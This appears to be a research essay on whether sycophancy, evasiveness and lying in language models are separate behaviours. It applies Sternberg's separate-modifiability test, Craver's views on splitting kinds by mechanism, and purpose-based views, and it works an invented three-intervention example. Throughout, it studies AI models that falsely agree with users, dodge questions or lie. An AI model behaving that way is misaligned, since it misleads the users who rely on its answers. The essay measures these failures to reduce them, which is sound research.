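The three modes of sycophancy that Jain and colleagues compared are easy to tell apart inside the model but hard to tell apart in its replies. Whether they count as distinct depends on which of the four claims someone is making. Each claim needs its own evidence, and different findings would defeat it:

| Claim | Evidence it requires | Finding that would defeat it |
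|---|---|---|
| Different by definition | Scoring rules that allow either behaviour without the other | The rules make one behaviour a type of the other |
| Distinct scores | Across many models, two tests of one behaviour agree clearly better with each other than with tests of the other behaviour, after allowing for noise and shared methods | Tests of different behaviours agree about as well as tests of the same one |
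| Separately changeable | Two interventions, each of which changes its target and passes an equivalence test on the other behaviour | On new prompts, the cross-effects exceed the margin, or a floor, a ceiling or the scoring formula explains the result |
| Separate mechanisms | Interventions on internal components whose results are much more likely if the mechanisms are separate than if they are shared | A shared mechanism predicts the results equally well, including those of combined interventions |

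### Separate modifiability

The psychologist Saul Sternberg worked out what it takes to show that two things are separately changeable. Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, defines two parts of a process as modules if it is possible to change each without changing the other. To test parts P and Q, an experimenter needs a measure of each part and two experimental factors, F and G, with these effects:

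- F changes the measure of P.
- F does not change the measure of Q.
- G changes the measure of Q.
- G does not change the measure of P.

An experimenter who tested only F could not tell whether Q was unaffected or its measure was insensitive. Finding that G changes the measure of Q removes that doubt. It also shows that G is strong enough to change something, which makes its lack of effect on P more convincing. If F changes both measures but G changes only Q's, Sternberg calls the result "partial modularity". It could mean that P influences Q but not the reverse.

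These conditions have the same form as a double dissociation, but a double dissociation usually compares two tasks, each of which involves a whole chain of processes. Sternberg compares parts of the process behind a single task. Research on sleep deprivation shows why this difference matters. Lack of sleep impairs performance on a wide range of tasks, and Dinges and Kribbs concluded in 1991 that sleepiness affects all cognitive functioning. Sanders and colleagues had studied reaction times within one task, varying how clear the stimulus was and how familiar the rule linking it to a response was. Lack of sleep changed the effect of an unclear stimulus but not the effect of an unfamiliar rule, so it seemed to impair recognition of the stimulus and not the choice of response. If every task involves some perception, a purely perceptual problem could impair them all.

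An intervention that lowers both sycophancy and evasiveness may have changed only one step that both behaviours use, such as detecting the user's opinion. To apply Sternberg's method more closely, researchers would measure the steps within one kind of reply, such as whether the model detects the user's opinion, whether it judges the claim to be false and which answer it then gives. Zhao and colleagues did something like this when they separated a model's judgement of harm from its refusal.

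Sternberg also wants the lack of an effect to hold generally. If F doesn't affect Q, that should be true at every level of G, so researchers should test the interventions together as well as separately.

Combined tests can help even when a score mixes two parts, if the experimenter knows how the parts combine. For example, the overall lying rate is (1 − e) × l, where e is the rate of evasion and l is the rate of lying among substantive answers. Suppose e and l are both 0.4, so 24 percent of replies are lies. One intervention lowers e to 0.2, which multiplies the overall rate by 4/3. Another lowers l to 0.22, which multiplies it by 0.55. If each intervention changes only its own part, using both should give 24 × 4/3 × 0.55 = 17.6 percent. Adding the two changes in percentage points would wrongly predict 21.2 percent. A result far from 17.6 percent would mean that the interventions interfere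 with each other, or that the model is more likely to evade some questions because it would otherwise lie.

Experiments can show that two parts are separately modifiable but not that they aren't, because a factor nobody has tried may change one without the other. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on a later paper by Sternberg, points out that he works out what data to expect if there are separate modules, whereas experimenters often want to know whether their data require more than one module. For that purpose, the important evidence is a non-monotonic relation between two measures, as in a reversed association.

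### How finely to divide a behaviour

Researchers cannot decide when to stop dividing a behaviour just by testing whether its parts can be modified separately. They could split sycophantic agreement by topic, by the user's tone, or by whether the user names an answer or only expresses doubt, and they would probably find some internal difference each time.

Finding a difference is easy partly because activations contain so many numbers. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can almost always separate 4,000 prompts perfectly into any two groups, even groups assigned at random. Testing the classifier on new prompts can expose a random split, but it can't show whether a real difference is trivial. The classifier that distinguished sums written in digits from the same sums written in words detected a real difference, but probably not two kinds of arithmetic.

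Jain and colleagues' three modes are harder to judge because they first produced the modes by giving the model different personas, so the probes might have detected only the persona instructions. But probes also separated the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy when the situation alone created the pressure to agree. Probes trained in one setting and tested in the other reached 81.7 percent accuracy after the researchers corrected for a constant difference between the two settings.

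Other results give less reason to keep all three. Removing the directions that characterised a mode caused less than 7 percent of the disruption caused by removing the whole layer's activation. An AI judge with five labels to choose from identified 72 percent of the approval-seeking replies but only 18.7 percent of the conflict-avoiding ones, slightly worse than guessing.

Splitting also makes each score less precise, because it leaves fewer transcripts for each subtype.

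### Splitting and lumping by mechanism

One possible rule is to count one behaviour per mechanism. Researchers would split a behaviour that two mechanisms produce and merge two behaviours that the same mechanism produces. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, examines when independent mechanisms justify a split. The patient HM could not retain new facts or events but could still learn new skills, which helped persuade neuroscientists that there is more than one kind of memory.

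The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran used similar reasoning to argue that the self is an illusion. A circle looks larger when small circles surround it, but when a poker chip replaces the circle, people reaching for it still open their fingers by the right amount. Conscious vision and the control of reaching therefore seem to use different systems. He concluded that no single thing in the brain corresponds to the self.

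Craver objects that the same rule would exclude mice and frogs, since each animal contains innumerable independent mechanisms. Craver would apply the rule to activities, such as remembering, but not to whole entities. On that view, the rule could apply to sycophancy, which is something a model does. But finding several mechanisms behind an assistant's persona would not show that the assistant had several personas.

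Even for activities, independent mechanisms do not always justify a split. Disease can damage one kidney and spare the other, but both filter blood in the same way, so there is only one kind of filtering. Craver therefore also requires a difference in what triggers the two activities, what role they play or how they arose. Like the kidneys, two attention heads might do the same thing, responding to the same prompts and making a model agree with users. Being able to ablate them separately would not show that there were two kinds of sycophancy.

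To apply the rule, researchers must also be able to tell when two mechanisms are the same. In *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), Craver argues that this depends partly on convention, and so does where one mechanism ends and another begins. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) use magnets as an example in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron but become magnetic in different ways, so they can count as one kind or three depending on how much detail the description includes. An electromagnet's power supply can count as part of the magnet or as a background condition. Similarly, the heads that carry a user's opinion could be part of a mechanism for sycophancy or just part of how the model reads a prompt.

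Researchers can answer such questions by deciding which differences matter for the behaviour they want to explain. That is circular if they were using the mechanism to determine what the behaviour was. Francken and colleagues accept this circularity but do not consider it vicious. Researchers can begin with a rough definition, look for mechanisms, revise the definition and repeat.

### Letting the purpose decide

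On a rival view, the right division depends on what people want to do with it. Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, contrasts realists, who think that natural kinds are independent of human interests, with anti-realists, who do not. The paper quotes Philip Kitcher as a pragmatist who holds that there is no higher standard for concepts than "the efficient satisfaction of the purposes of inquiry". Danks, in *Goal-dependence in (scientific) ontology*, argues that two theories of the same subject can conflict about what exists even when each is best for some goal. Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, says that the goals need not be scientific and also considers ethical and environmental ones.

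A regulator concerned about misinformed users might reasonably count false agreement and other lies together. Engineers who have to reduce them might need two categories if the two behaviours respond to different training. These purposes do not change how the behaviours respond, so a fall in the regulator's combined score would not show that both kinds of falsehood had become rarer.

*How to build a cognitive ontology* proposes a procedure that uses both kinds of consideration. Researchers collect the tests for a concept such as working memory and group them by several criteria, which might include brain data and experts' judgements of similarity. They weight the criteria according to their purpose, though how to set the weights is still an open question. They then check how well the resulting groups work in practice, and only name them after that. The procedure is meant to avoid creating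 a separate concept for every test or a concept so broad that it hides important differences.

A reasonable rule is to split a category of model behaviour only if some intervention affects its two parts differently, by more than a margin chosen in advance, on prompts that were not used to find the split. The difference should also matter for a practical decision. By this rule, a company that monitors only a model's replies has some reason to track approval-seeking separately, but little reason to do the same for conflict avoidance. A researcher who studies how models represent social pressure might still keep all three modes.

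### An invented example with three interventions

Suppose a model has a rate of 40 percent for each of sycophancy, evasiveness and lying. The researchers measure evasiveness and lying on questions for which the user has not suggested an answer, so no reply counts as both sycophancy and a lie. The lying rate is the share of substantive answers that are lies. Each rate comes from 2,000 independent replies. Three interventions change the rates by these numbers of percentage points:

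| Intervention | Sycophancy | Evasiveness | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −25 | +1 | −2 |
| B | 0 | −20 | −1 |
| C | −12 | 0 | −18 |

The researchers decided beforehand that a cross-effect of less than 5 points would be too small to matter. The 90 percent confidence interval for A's effect on lying runs from about −4.5 to 0.5, which is within that margin, so the effect passes the equivalence test. The other changes of 0 or 1 point pass too. With a margin of 3 points, only the two changes of 0 would pass, and the data would not establish any double dissociation.

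With the 5-point margin, evasiveness shows a double dissociation from both sycophancy and lying. A reduces sycophancy, B reduces evasiveness, and C reduces both sycophancy and lying, each without changing the other behaviours. Sycophancy and lying show only a one-way dissociation, because A reduces sycophancy alone but none of the three reduces lying alone.

The sycophancy and lying rates also form a reversed association, so no single quantity with monotonic effects on both can explain them. Both rates are lower with C than in the original model, but compared with C, A has a lower sycophancy rate (15 against 28 percent) and a higher lying rate (38 against 22 percent). C might reduce the model's willingness to say things it represents as false, which would affect both behaviours, while A might reduce only the weight the model gives to the user's opinion. Alternatively, C could have changed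 two unrelated things, especially if it was a form of fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment could have led to the wrong conclusion. With 100 replies per rate, the 12-point fall in sycophancy under C would have a standard error of about 6.6 points and would not be statistically significant, whereas the 18-point fall in lying would be. A researcher who treated a non-significant change as no change could then conclude that all three behaviours can be changed separately. The conclusion also depends on the denominator. As a share of all replies, lies would rise from 24 to about 31 percent under B only because the model dodges fewer questions, and evasiveness and lying would no longer show a double dissociation.

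A report on the full experiment could say:

> In this model, on these prompts, evasiveness can be changed separately from sycophancy and lying, with cross-effects of less than 5 percentage points. One intervention reduced sycophancy without meaningfully changing lying, but the only intervention that reduced lying also reduced sycophancy. More than one underlying quantity therefore affects sycophancy and lying, though the two may share a process. The results do not show that any of the three behaviours has a separate mechanism.

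This wording makes no claim about distinct scores, which would require tests on many models.

### What would change the verdict

Tests on new prompts could narrow the claim. If intervention A raised evasiveness by 10 points on medical questions, these interventions would change sycophancy and evasiveness separately only on some topics. For example, when Vennemeyer and colleagues tested their steering vectors on common misconceptions, the selectivity ratio for genuine agreement was 2.9, just below their threshold of 3.

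Another model could give a different result, as Gemma and Llama did for factual and opinion sycophancy. This difference would limit how far the verdict generalises, but it would not make the verdict wrong for the original model.

An intervention that reduced lying by 15 points and changed sycophancy by less than the margin could strengthen the claim by completing the double dissociation. If A is a steering vector, the researchers could try applying C together with A reversed at half strength. If the effects are additive, sycophancy would rise by 0.5 points, evasiveness would fall by 0.5 and lying would fall by 17. Lying would then be changeable on its own, but this would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because two effects on sycophancy would be cancelling each other out.

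Ablation would be more informative about mechanisms. If completely removing one component eliminated sycophancy but left evasiveness unchanged, and removing another did the reverse, the case for at least partly separate mechanisms would be much stronger. The researchers would first have to rule out that a removal had damaged an ability the behaviour depends on, or that a backup component had hidden the removal's effect.
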